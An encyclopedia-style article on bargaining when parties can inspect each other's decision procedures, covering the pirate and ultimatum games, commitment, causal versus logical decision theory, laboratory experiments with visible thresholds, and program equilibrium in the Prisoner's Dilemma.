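# Bargaining when each party can inspect the other's decision procedure

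## The pirate game and the prediction of lopsided offers

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Bargaining is one of its main subjects. The simplest bargain is the take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which a proposer names a division of some good and a responder accepts or rejects it. If both parties care only about their own share, the standard analysis predicts that the proposer keeps almost everything.

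That answer depends on what each party knows about the other's decision procedure, meaning whatever produces a party's choices, such as a rule, a computer program, a trained model or a way of reasoning. Ordinarily a party can only infer how the other will choose. If it can inspect the other's procedure before settling its own choice, as one program might read another's source code, the reasoning behind the standard answer no longer holds without changes. Two textbook games, one with five parties and one with two, illustrate that reasoning.

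### Five pirates and a hundred coins

Five pirates, A, B, C, D and E in order of seniority, have 100 gold coins to divide. The most senior pirate proposes a division in whole coins, and all the pirates, including the proposer, vote on it. The proposal passes if at least half of them vote for it, because the proposer has the casting vote in a tie. If it fails, the others throw the proposer overboard and the next most senior pirate makes a new proposal. Each pirate wants above all to stay alive, and then to get as many coins as possible. If two outcomes are equal in both respects, each pirate prefers the one in which another pirate is thrown overboard. Ian Stewart's column "A Puzzle for Pirates" (*Scientific American*, May 1999) adds that the pirates do not trust one another to keep side deals, and that all of them are rational and know that the others are.

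A need not give most of the gold away, even though A's life is at stake. To show why, Stewart starts from the end of the game, because a pirate's vote depends on what will happen if the proposal fails. Solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming a best choice at each step, is called backward induction.

If only D and E remain, D's own vote is half the total, which is enough to pass a proposal, so D proposes to keep all 100 coins.

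When C, D and E remain, C needs one other vote. D will get everything if C drowns, so no offer can win D's vote. E will get nothing if C drowns, so one coin is enough to win E's vote. With zero coins, E would be equally well off either way and would vote to drown C. C therefore proposes 99 coins for C, 0 for D and 1 for E.

From here it helps to think in prices, as the economist Steven Landsburg does in *Are You Smarter Than Google?* (2015), a series of posts on his blog The Big Questions. A pirate's price is the smallest number of coins that beats what that pirate expects if the proposal fails. With four pirates left, B needs one other vote. If B's proposal fails, C will get 99 coins, D nothing and E 1, so C's price is 100, D's is 1 and E's is 2. One coin wouldn't win E's vote, because E can get the same amount by voting no and would also get to see B drown. B therefore buys D's vote. With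 all five aboard, A needs two other votes, and the cheapest are C's and E's.

| Pirates left | Price of each vote, in coins | Proposal that passes |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | D needs no other vote | D 100, E 0 |
| C, D, E | D not for sale, E 1 | C 99, D 0, E 1 |
| B, C, D, E | C 100, D 1, E 2 | B 99, C 0, D 1, E 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | B 100, C 1, D 2, E 1 | A 98, B 0, C 1, D 0, E 1 |

So A keeps 98 coins. C and E vote yes for one coin each because a refusal would leave them with none.

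The proposer's advantage comes from these low prices and disappears when there are too many votes to buy. Stewart's column describes a variant by Stephen Omohundro with 500 pirates and the same 100 coins. If the pirates are numbered from the meekest up, number 201 can survive only by giving all the gold away, one coin each to 100 others. Number 203 needs 102 votes but has only one and can buy only 100 more, so 203 drowns whatever the proposal. Number 204 keeps no gold but survives, because 203 votes yes for free to avoid having to propose next. With 500 pirates, 44 go overboard before a proposal passes, and the pirate who makes it keeps no gold.

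### The ultimatum game

In the three-pirate stage, C can buy only E's vote, and E gets nothing by refusing C's offer. The ultimatum game reduces this situation to two parties, a proposer and a responder, who both get nothing if the responder refuses. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, define it as follows. The proposer splits a sum p into x for itself and y for the responder, with x + y = p. The responder learns the split, then chooses δ = 1 (accept) or δ = 0 (reject). The proposer receives δx and the responder receives δy.

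Suppose the proposer has $10 to divide and must offer the responder a whole number of dollars from 1 to 9. Backward induction starts with the responder, who chooses between the offer and nothing. A responder who cares only about its own money accepts anything from $1 up. The proposer foresees this, so it offers $1 and keeps $9. Smaller increments make the result more extreme. With steps of five cents, David Levine notes in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the proposer should ask for and get at least $9.95.

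The range starts at $1 because an offer of zero would leave the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and the theory would not predict which one they would choose. Güth and Kocher therefore say that the responder gets at most the smallest positive amount. In the pirate game, the taste for drownings breaks this tie, so a pirate who would get the same amount either way votes to reject.

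The more basic solution concept, which applies to policies, gives a very different answer from backward induction. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule for what a party will do in every situation it may face. Levine describes it as a set of instructions that one could give to a friend or program on a computer. In the $10 game, the proposer's policy is a single number. The responder's policy accepts or rejects each of nine possible offers, so the responder has 2⁹ = 512 possible policies. Many of these are odd, such as accepting only $3 and $7. The natural ones accept every offer at or above some amount, called the acceptance threshold.

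A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the responder's threshold is $5 and the proposer offers $5. The proposer would get nothing if it offered less and would keep less if it offered more. The responder cannot get more than $5 by switching policy, because the definition holds the proposer's offer fixed. So the even split is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to a threshold of $9 with an offer of $9, and to every other whole-dollar split.

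Each of the 512 responder policies, except the one that refuses everything, has exactly one best reply, which is to offer the smallest sum that the policy accepts. Each resulting pair is an equilibrium. Leaving aside policies that randomise, this gives 511 Nash equilibria, which cover all nine splits. Güth and Kocher state more generally that every distribution of the sum is an equilibrium outcome.

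In the even-split equilibrium, the proposer offers $5 because the responder's policy is to refuse $1, $2, $3 and $4. This policy costs the responder nothing, since the proposer never makes those offers. But if the proposer did offer $1, a responder who could choose again at that point would accept it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a refinement Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes threats that a player would not carry out. It requires the policies to be best replies to each other from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Each of the nine possible offers begins a subgame, meaning the rest of the game from that point, and in each the responder's best choice is to accept. Only the policy of accepting every offer survives, and the best reply to it is to offer $1, so just one of the 511 equilibria is subgame perfect.

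People do not play the way the induction predicts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers, where the median sum was $10. Proposers offered 40.4 percent on average, and responders turned down 16.2 percent of offers. The average offer in single studies ranged from 26 percent among participants in Peru to 51 percent in a Japanese group. Larger sums lowered the offered share only slightly, by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes. Güth and Kocher report that responders refuse low offers often enough that proposers do better to avoid making them. They take this as evidence against the idea that people care only about their own payoff, but leave open whether people are rational in some broader sense. Levine agrees that responders are plainly not selfish, and a generous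 offer is good strategy for a proposer who expects low offers to fail. These results are evidence against the $1 offer as a prediction about people, but they do not show that two parties who cared only about money would split the $10 differently than the induction predicts.

### What the prediction takes for granted

Even purely selfish parties reach the lopsided result only if each responder or voter decides after the offer is made, votes as if its own vote were decisive, is known to reason this way, and cannot commit itself beforehand.

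The timing matters because an answer given after the offer cannot influence it. By then, the responder can only take or refuse the $1, even if being harder to please might have brought a larger offer.

The condition about decisive votes makes no difference in the ultimatum game, where the single responder always decides, but it matters a great deal when there are several voters. Suppose A proposes to keep all 100 coins and everyone votes yes. B, C, D and E would all like the proposal to fail, but none of them can make it fail by switching alone, so none has a reason to switch. In a later post on The Big Questions, Landsburg accepts that this is a Nash equilibrium and admits that he had taught the standard answer for years before a student persuaded him that it had a gap.

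Subgame perfection does not single out one division either, as a reader of the blog who signed as Xan observed. For any division of the coins, there is an equilibrium in which all five pirates vote yes to that division and no to every other. A proposal needs three votes, so no single pirate can change either result by switching votes, and A proposes that division because A would drown after proposing any other. Without a further assumption about voting, the five-pirate game therefore has as many possible outcomes as there are ways to divide the gold.

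Several readers objected that nobody would vote against their own interest en masse. That seems true of sensible pirates, but it does not follow from their rationality alone and has to be assumed. Theorists usually do this by excluding weakly dominated votes, which never do better than the alternative and sometimes do worse. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, describe this exclusion as standard and adopt it for their own voting game.

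Their paper also bears on whether the parties know how the others reason. A's proposal is safe only if C and E work out what B would do, which requires them to work out what C would do after that, and so on down to D and E. A has to be confident that they will. Another of Landsburg's readers raised an old puzzle about this reasoning: the three-pirate stage can arise only after two proposals have failed, and by the induction neither should have failed. Pirates who reached that stage would have some evidence that their shipmates do not reason as the solution assumes, yet the solution still assumes that everyone reasons as before.

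A little doubt about the other party can change the outcome. Levine illustrates this with a game of Selten's in which a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, both it and the incumbent get 0. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which leaves each at −2, or give way, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent −1. Subgame perfection predicts entry, since fighting hurts the incumbent more than giving way. But if there is a one percent chance that a fight instead gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 0, and only the entrant knows which case holds, there is an equilibrium in which the incumbent fights any entry, the response that subgame perfection had ruled out. The entrant then stays out in the ordinary case and enters in the rare one. Each party would do strictly worse by departing from this equilibrium.

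Agranov and colleagues tested a bargaining game in which the chain of reasoning can be short or long. In the three-round version of their example, Alice, Bob and Carol propose in that order how to divide a dollar, and a majority vote decides. If every proposal fails, each receives a fixed default payment. Suppose Alice's default is smaller than Bob's. Carol, proposing last, would offer Alice her default to win her vote and leave Bob with nothing. Bob, proposing second, would therefore offer Alice the same amount and leave Carol with nothing. Since Carol would get nothing if Alice's opening proposal failed, in equilibrium Alice takes the whole dollar with Carol's vote.

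In laboratory experiments, students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine moved away from this prediction as the number of rounds grew. When Caltech proposers sought one weak partner's vote, they kept an average of 77 percent in one-round games, 69 percent in two-round games and just over half in three-round games. Across all three-round games, first proposers ended up with less than half of the prize. A taste for fairness can't easily explain the decline by itself, because the theory reduces every longer game to a one-round game with different default payments. Voters in the longer games also began to give weight to fairness, and given how they voted, the more equal offers were close to the best a proposer could make.

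The remaining rule is that pirates cannot bind themselves beforehand. A commitment here means a policy fixed in advance that its owner cannot revise later. One of Landsburg's readers proposed that the most junior pirate, E, commit to refusing the 99, 0, 1 division in the hope of a better one. The reasoning is sound, because if E really could not accept a single coin, C would have to offer more or drown. Landsburg replied that his pirates cannot credibly commit to anything against their own interests, and under that rule the standard offers stand. Another reader thought the standard solution held unless pirates could make such commitments or were robots that exchanged source code at the start.

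Levine argues that a commitment works only if it is credible and the other side knows about it. In the market game, the incumbent can make its threat credible by increasing what it loses by giving way from 1 to 3, so that fighting becomes the better choice once a rival has entered. To show why the other side must know, he cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union switches on an automatic doomsday device on a Friday and plans to announce it on the Monday, but an American general attacks over the weekend. Similarly, in the $10 game, a responder that has committed to refusing anything under $5 without letting the proposer see the commitment receives an offer of $1 and must turn it down.

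## When only one party can be read

A commitment to reject low offers gains the responder nothing if it is secret, but if the proposer can read it before making an offer, the responder can end up with most of the money. Whether being readable helps the responder depends on what decision procedure the proposer finds.

### Reading a choice and reading a fixed policy

Suppose the responder in the $10 game is a computer program and the proposer can read its source code. One such program waits for the offer, then accepts or rejects it, depending on which gets it more money. The proposer sees from the code that the program would accept $1, and offers $1. Reading the code doesn't change the outcome, because backward induction already assumes that the proposer knows how the responder will choose.

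A different program rejects only offers below $9, and nobody can change it before the game ends. The proposer gets nothing if it offers $8 or less and keeps $1 if it offers $9, so a proposer that cares only about its own money offers $9.

Backward induction gives the same answer if the responder's choice of policy is treated as the first move of the game. Of the responder's 512 policies, 256 accept $1 and so lead the proposer to offer $1. Only the policy of accepting $9 and nothing else leads to an offer of $9. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that a responder who can commit first has the same incentives as the proposer in the ordinary ultimatum game. The split is still lopsided, but it now favors the responder.

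A responder without unalterable code can still bring this about by using a contract that penalizes it for accepting low offers. *The Ultimatum Game*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a version with $100 in which the responder shows the proposer a cryptographic contract that destroys $1,000 of the responder's money if the responder accepts anything except $99. In the $10 game, a penalty of slightly more than $8 for accepting less than $9 would be enough, because $8 is the largest offer the responder has to refuse. Even a responder that simply takes the better option at the last moment will then turn down $8.

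The threat works because a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. Rabin (1997), in *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency*, argues that a proposer who knows the responder's threshold will always make an acceptable offer in the ultimatum game. He contrasts this with a game in which the responder can do only limited damage. In that game, the proposer can split $20 evenly or keep $18, and a responder left with $2 can give up 10 cents to cut the proposer's $18 to $15. A visible policy of retaliating would not change the proposer's offer, because $15 is still more than the $10 from an even split.

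Suppose instead that only the responder can read the other party, and that the proposer's program always offers $1. A responder that sees this before settling its own policy knows that no threshold will bring a larger offer, so it accepts the $1 rather than get nothing. The split is the same as in the ordinary game, but the fixed offer also protects the proposer. A proposer that read the responder's policy and then made the most profitable offer would get only $1 against a responder that insisted on $9. Being able to read the other party can therefore be a disadvantage if the other party knows about it and can commit.

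| What one party can read or fix | Offer and answer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reads the other, and each knows that the other will take its best option | $1, accepted | $9 | $1 |
| The proposer reads that the responder will take its best option when the offer arrives | $1, accepted | $9 | $1 |
| The proposer reads a fixed policy of rejecting anything below $9 | $9, accepted | $1 | $9 |
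| The responder has that fixed policy, but the proposer cannot read it | $1, rejected | $0 | $0 |
| The responder reads that the proposer will make its most profitable offer, but cannot fix a policy of its own | $1, accepted | $9 | $1 |
| The responder reads a fixed policy of offering $1 | $1, accepted | $9 | $1 |

The table leaves out the case where both parties have fixed demands that add up to more than $10, in which case both get nothing. It also assumes that whoever reads a policy is certain of it. A demand for $9 works only if the proposer is nearly certain that the responder will hold to it. Suppose the proposer assigns probability f to the responder insisting on $9, and otherwise expects it to accept any offer. Offering $1 earns the proposer 9(1 − f) dollars on average, while offering $9 earns $1 for sure, so the proposer gives in only if f is above 8/9. If the possible threshold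 is $5 instead, offering $5 earns the proposer $5 for sure, which is better than offering $1 once f is above 4/9. A responder may therefore do better with the smaller demand when the proposer is unsure of its policy.

### Whether refusing a dollar can be rational

When the proposer reads the $9 policy correctly, the responder never has to refuse an offer. But a proposer might misread the policy, or not read it, and offer $1. A responder bound by a contract will then refuse, since accepting would cost it more than the dollar. It is less clear what a responder should do if it is still free to accept and cares only about money.

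The answer depends on the theory of rational choice. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and picks the act with the highest total. They disagree about what "given the act" means. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, on the explanatory website Arbital, compares three answers. In the formulas, U(o) is the value of an outcome o, P is probability, and Σ is the sum over all outcomes.

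Evidential decision theory scores an act a by Σ U(o) · P(o | a), which is how good the agent would find the news that it had done a. Causal decision theory uses Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a)), where do(a) means intervening to set the act while leaving everything the act does not cause unchanged.

Arbital illustrates the difference with a parasite that supposedly makes people fonder of cats. A vet has certified that a particular cat does not carry it. Petting this cat cannot infect anyone, but it is evidence that the person already has the parasite. An evidential reasoner treats that evidence as a reason not to pet the cat, and a causal reasoner does not. Most decision theorists side with the causal reasoner here, and Arbital calls the causal theory the academic standard.

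Logical decision theory is a newer family of theories, developed mainly by a small group of computer scientists. A logical decision theory agent asks which output of its own algorithm would have the best results, counting every place where that output matters, including another party's prediction of it. In the updateless form that Arbital gives, the agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single act. It finds the policy π that maximises Σ U(o) · P(o, given that this algorithm's output is π), then does what π prescribes for what it has observed. Its observations don't affect which policy it chooses.

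In a thought experiment known as Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a ride in return for $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, a causal reasoner would not pay, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential reasoner would not pay either, because they already know the rescue has happened, so refusing would not be evidence against it. The driver can tell in the desert that neither would pay, and leaves them there. A logical reasoner pays, because a traveller whose algorithm output "don't pay" would never have reached town.

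Refusing a dollar has the same structure. Once offered $1, a causal reasoner accepts because accepting makes it $1 richer. An evidential reasoner also accepts, since it has already seen the offer and refusing would not be evidence of a better one. A logical reasoner's answer depends on how the proposer arrived at the offer. If the proposer worked out the responder's policy first, accepting everything leads to an offer of $1, while rejecting anything below $9 leads to an offer of $9. The logical reasoner therefore adopts the $9 policy and so refuses $1. Arbital draws this conclusion for a causal proposer that knows for certain it is facing a logical responder.

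With a perfect reader, the instruction to refuse $1 is never used, because it prevents the offer from being made. With an imperfect reader, the instruction sometimes costs the responder a dollar, but it can still be worth having. Suppose the proposer reads the policy with probability r and otherwise offers $1. The $9 policy then earns 9r dollars on average, while accepting everything always earns $1, so the $9 policy is better whenever r is greater than 1/9. If r is zero, a logical reasoner accepts the dollar, as anyone else would.

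Arbital acknowledges gaps in the theory. Nobody has a general method for working out what would follow if an algorithm had a different output from its actual one. Two methods cover special cases. One adds the output as a premise in a proof system, and the other adds it as a node in a causal diagram. Nobody has derived a unique solution for two logical reasoners playing the ultimatum game against each other, although Arbital reports an informal proposal in which the responder refuses low offers only some of the time.

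Following the formula can also mean giving in to an opponent. If the proposer is visibly fixed on offering $1, no policy earns the responder more than $1, so a logical reasoner following the formula as written takes the dollar. This seems harmless if the proposer would have offered $1 to anyone, but more troubling if it adopted the fixed offer because it foresaw that the responder would give in. Arbital describes a similar problem with blackmail, in which a cleverer opponent makes a threat that depends on the agent's choice of policy, and an agent following the formula gives in. According to Arbital, a satisfactory theory would resist such threats, but deriving one is an open problem.

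### Commitment as an alternative ground for refusal

A causal reasoner can also reach the $9 policy by committing to it in advance. If it knows that a proposer is going to read it, it can sign a contract or rewrite its own code beforehand, which causes the proposer to offer more. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay that disputes several common claims about how advanced AI systems would bargain, makes the general point that a causal reasoner can commit to a policy that is worth having in advance, even if the policy leads to a worse choice later. The reasoner can still reason causally when the time comes to choose, because the commitment has already removed the other options.

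Arbital objects that needing commitments is a sign of incoherence. Its example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the box only if it predicted that the player would take the box alone. A causal reasoner takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the box. But if it had known about the game in advance, it would have paid $10 for a gunman to threaten to shoot it for taking both. After the predictor had left, the reasoner would pay another $10 to get rid of the gunman. Arbital compares this to paying to throw a switch and then paying again to throw it back. A logical reasoner never needs the gunman, because it never wishes that its later self would choose differently.

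The comparison is not entirely fair to the causal reasoner. The gunman is useful before the prediction and useless after it, so the causal reasoner makes the two payments in different circumstances. Someone who pays to have a switch flipped back and forth has had no such change. Still, the example shows that a causal reasoner can be worse off without a gunman, while a logical reasoner would not be.

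Arbital mainly argues that logical reasoners tend to end up richer. The critical essay replies that a causal reasoner can usually get the same gains by committing. It accepts that a logical reasoner might cooperate without having foreseen the situation, but doubts that this is much of an advantage. An agent that adopted logical decision theory in advance also made a commitment. If it adopts the theory only when the situation arises, someone still has to show that the other party's decision depends on the agent's, and consulting the same theory on paper does not establish that. The essay adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, favour causal behaviour in problems like Newcomb's.

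The dependence is easier to establish when a proposer reads a responder's code than when two strangers reason in similar ways, because the proposer can get its prediction directly by running the responder's program on every possible offer. The two theories still differ in how they treat timing. Suppose the proposer copies the responder's code on Monday and makes its offer on Friday. A causal reasoner will sign the contract if it learns of this on the Sunday before, but not if it learns on Tuesday, because by then the proposer has its copy and a new contract could only cost the responder money. A logical reasoner refuses $1 on Friday in either case, because the program now deciding is the same one the proposer copied.

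So the choice of theory matters when someone reads the responder before it can commit. Opinions differ on how often this happens. Arbital suggests that markets read central banks this way. A central bank would like investors to believe that it will not rescue reckless institutions, but investors can foresee that it will want to when the time comes. The critical essay argues that most supposed everyday examples are not real ones. For instance, a job candidate who resolves to be bold does better because the resolution makes the candidate act confidently.

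The disagreement hardly matters if the responder can choose its policy before anyone inspects it. Both theories then recommend the policy that will bring the largest offer, provided the proposer can see that policy. Arbital itself notes that even a causal reasoner has reason to ask what algorithm it would like other people to find.

### People who can see the threshold

Experiments with visible thresholds show that responders gain, but by much less than the move from $1 to $9. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer kept 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer did not see. In another version, the proposer saw the minimum on a computer screen before making an offer, and the responder could not accept less afterwards. If both cared only about money, the responder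 in that version should have asked for 10 euros and received it.

Responders who could commit asked for roughly an even split. They demanded significantly less than proposers did in the ordinary game, although the incentives were the same. Chlaß and Miettinen also found that visible commitments nearly eliminated failed bargains in the later rounds, while bargains in the ordinary game continued to fail. This is close to what Rabin's argument suggests, since a proposer who knows the threshold does not have to guess it.

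Poulsen's *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (2007) describes an earlier experiment in which Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let responders commit themselves by sending a delegate under a pay contract that the proposer could see and nobody could renegotiate. A responder could make the delegate hold out for the largest possible share by paying only for bringing back exactly that amount, but none did. Responders still received 48.8 percent of the money with a delegate, compared with 39.2 percent without one, while the proposers' share fell from 49.2 to 39.4 percent. The two sides together got about 88 percent in both versions, so the commitment moved money from proposers to responders without noticeably changing the likelihood of agreement.

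Proposers also gained when they had the delegate, although in theory they already had all the commitment they needed. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to the delegate serving as a kind of hostage. Rejecting an offer left the delegate unpaid, which apparently made responders more reluctant to reject, and proposers took advantage by having their delegates offer less.

The responders show restraint partly because people who see a high threshold often refuse to meet it. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers learn the responder's minimum for free before making an offer. A purely selfish proposer should look and then offer exactly the minimum, and a responder who expected this should set the minimum as high as possible. Many proposers instead offered half without looking. Most of those who looked would not offer more than half, even when they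 knew the responder would reject half. Both looking and using the information to maximise earnings became more common as the experiment went on, so experienced players may do both more often than these results suggest.

Responders in that experiment set higher minimums when proposers could look, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicts. In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Poulsen and Tan (2004) reported that the option of looking lowered proposers' earnings, raised responders' earnings and increased overall waste. The waste seems at odds with the smooth agreements that Chlaß and Miettinen later found. The results probably differ because Chlaß and Miettinen showed every proposer the commitment, while Poulsen and Tan's responders could raise their demands without knowing whether the proposer would see them.

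A proposer who sees a threshold of $9 is in much the same position as a responder offered $1, and people reject such offers often enough to make them a poor choice. A responder who asks for half may therefore be making the most profitable demand against human opponents. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit their results best. These motives limit what the experiments can show about parties that care only about money, as they did in ordinary ultimatum experiments.

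Poulsen's own experiment gives clearer evidence that a commitment works only if the other side can see it. Two players, A and B, each demanded a share of 100 points, with A going first. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. Before A moved, B could commit to not seeing A's demand. If B sees a demand of 90, B can only take 10 or leave both with nothing, so A has reason to ask for a lot. If B will not see the demand, A cannot count on B to give way, and half each is the obvious split.

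When A could see whether B had asked to see A's demand, the share of B players who asked fell from over 60 percent at the start to under 15 percent by the end of 15 rounds. B players earned an average of 46.3 points when they did not look and 31.2 when they did. In another version, where A did not learn B's choice, B players earned 21.4 points when they did not look and 33.7 when they did. B players chose whether to look in each round, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the people who made each choice. Still, as the theory predicts, B players who did not look earned more than those who did only when A could see their choice. Poulsen suggests that players took time to learn the first version because people usually consider information valuable.

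### Evolution when past acceptances become known

A population of simple strategies can adapt to visible thresholds even if no player reasons about them. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models players who divide a sum of 1 and act equally often as proposer and responder. A player's strategy consists of the amount p it offers as proposer and the threshold q below which it rejects offers as responder. Higher-earning strategies spread through the population by imitation or inheritance.

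In a small version with only a high offer and a low offer, both less than half, three strategies matter. One offers low and accepts low, another offers high and accepts only high, and a third offers high but would accept low. If players know nothing about each other's past, the first strategy always takes over eventually. When everyone offers high, players who would accept low earn the same as those who wouldn't, so they can become more common by chance. Low offers then become profitable and spread.

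A little information about responders changes this. Suppose that high offerers reduce their offer by an average amount *a* when they face someone who would accept less. Among high offerers, those who also insist on high offers then earn *a* more than those who would accept less, whichever of these two types they are paired with, so the type that would accept less dies out. Either the all-low or the all-high strategy can then take over, depending on which is more common at the start, but the all-high strategy does so from a wider range of starting points. Random disturbances favour the all-high strategy in the long run, even if *a* is very small. With full information about responders, it always takes over.

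Nowak and colleagues also simulated the full range of strategies in a population of 100, with each player taking each role about 50 times per generation. A fraction w of the players learned of every accepted deal. A proposer offered either its own p or the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally tested a slightly lower offer. With w at zero, offers and thresholds both settled near zero. As w rose, both moved close to one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and punishment*, found that reputation plays a similar role in a wider set of small games. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, found that responders' share grows steadily as correct information about thresholds becomes more likely and cheaper.

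A record of accepted deals reveals less than the policy itself, because it doesn't show how a responder would treat an offer lower than any it has received. The even split in these simulations also depends partly on a restriction. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies with p + q ≤ 1, reasoning that players should demand at least as much for themselves when proposing as when responding. If everyone uses the same strategy and deals go through, p must be at least q, so the restriction keeps q from rising above one half. Nowak and colleagues report in a note that without the restriction, when proposers know thresholds perfectly, evolution leads them to offer almost the full amount, much like the $9 offer in the $10 game.

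## Program equilibrium and the splits it can support

If both parties can fix their policies in advance and read each other's, each may want its own policy to depend on the other's. A proposer might commit to offering $5 to a responder that has committed to accepting $5, and $1 to anyone else. Conditional commitments like this can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Conditional commitments can also leave the outcome undetermined. If two players each promise to copy the other's move, any matching pair of moves keeps both promises.

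The solution is to make each party's policy depend on the text of the other party's policy, not on the move that policy produces. Computer programs suit this well because a computer can run a program and another program can read it. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) traces this double role to John von Neumann, who was also a founder of game theory.

### The program game

A program game starts from an ordinary game, called the base game. Each party submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other program's code as input and outputs a move in the base game, and the parties get whatever the base game pays for those moves. If party 1 submits p₁ and party 2 submits p₂, party i's payoff is

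Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where uᵢ is its payoff function in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The pair (p₁, p₂) is one if U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q that party 1 could have submitted instead, and the same holds for party 2.

The parties submit their programs simultaneously, so neither party can read the other's program before choosing its own, but the programs read each other when they run. A party thinking of switching programs must therefore take into account that the other side's program will read the new one and may respond with a different move.

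The definition also requires every program to eventually output a move. If two programs each began by running the other to find out what it would do, neither would finish. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a programming language without loops, and he heavily penalizes submitting a faulty program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the set of allowed programs so that any two of them finish when run on each other.

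Several people had the idea independently. The economist R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished paper in 1984. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to press. He credits the game theorist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players with the numerical codes of their own programs written on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein included the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz coined the name "program equilibrium" in 2004.

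### Cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma

All of them used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show what readable programs can do. In Howard's version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

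Now suppose that both players submit this program:

```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. Unlike in the base game, a player can't defect while the other goes on cooperating, because defecting requires submitting different code, which makes the other program defect too.

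A program can check whether another program's code matches its own without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard does this with a text in two halves. The first is a set of instructions, and the second is the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Howard's paper includes a working version in BASIC.

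Howard also imagines a tournament with five copies of this program and five copies of a program that always defects, in which every copy plays every other copy once. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of the identical-code program gets 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Howard meant the program to clarify Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. It is hard to say what makes one player's decision depend on the other's in Rapoport's argument, but in Howard's model it is clear, because each program checks the other's code. Howard answers the objection that two copies of a program are one player, with no game between them, by noting that the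 programs could compare only the code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else.

Comparing code is fragile, because an extra space in one copy is enough to make both programs defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes programs that cooperate without identical code.

When players can read each other's programs, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium. Each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always makes the equilibrium move. If one player's program always defects, the other player can do no better than submit a program that also defects.

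### The commitment folk theorem

The same method works in other games, provided that each party has something to lose by deviating. How much it can lose depends on the least that the other party can hold it to. Suppose the other party chooses the strategy that is worst for party i, and party i makes its best reply. The result is party i's minimum,

vᵢ = min over the other's strategies of (max over i's strategies of uᵢ),

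where the strategies may include randomising. In Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma each player's minimum is 1, because a player that faces a defector does best by defecting. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least as high as the party's minimum.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-party game with finitely many moves, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every individually rational outcome. A commitment device can be a program, a contract or a representative, as long as it selects a definite move in response to each device the other party might choose. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive toward everyone else. If the dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers.

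Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games. Patient players who meet repeatedly can support the same range of payoffs by threatening to punish a deviation in later rounds. In a single game, a program that can read a deviation in the other's code can punish it at once.

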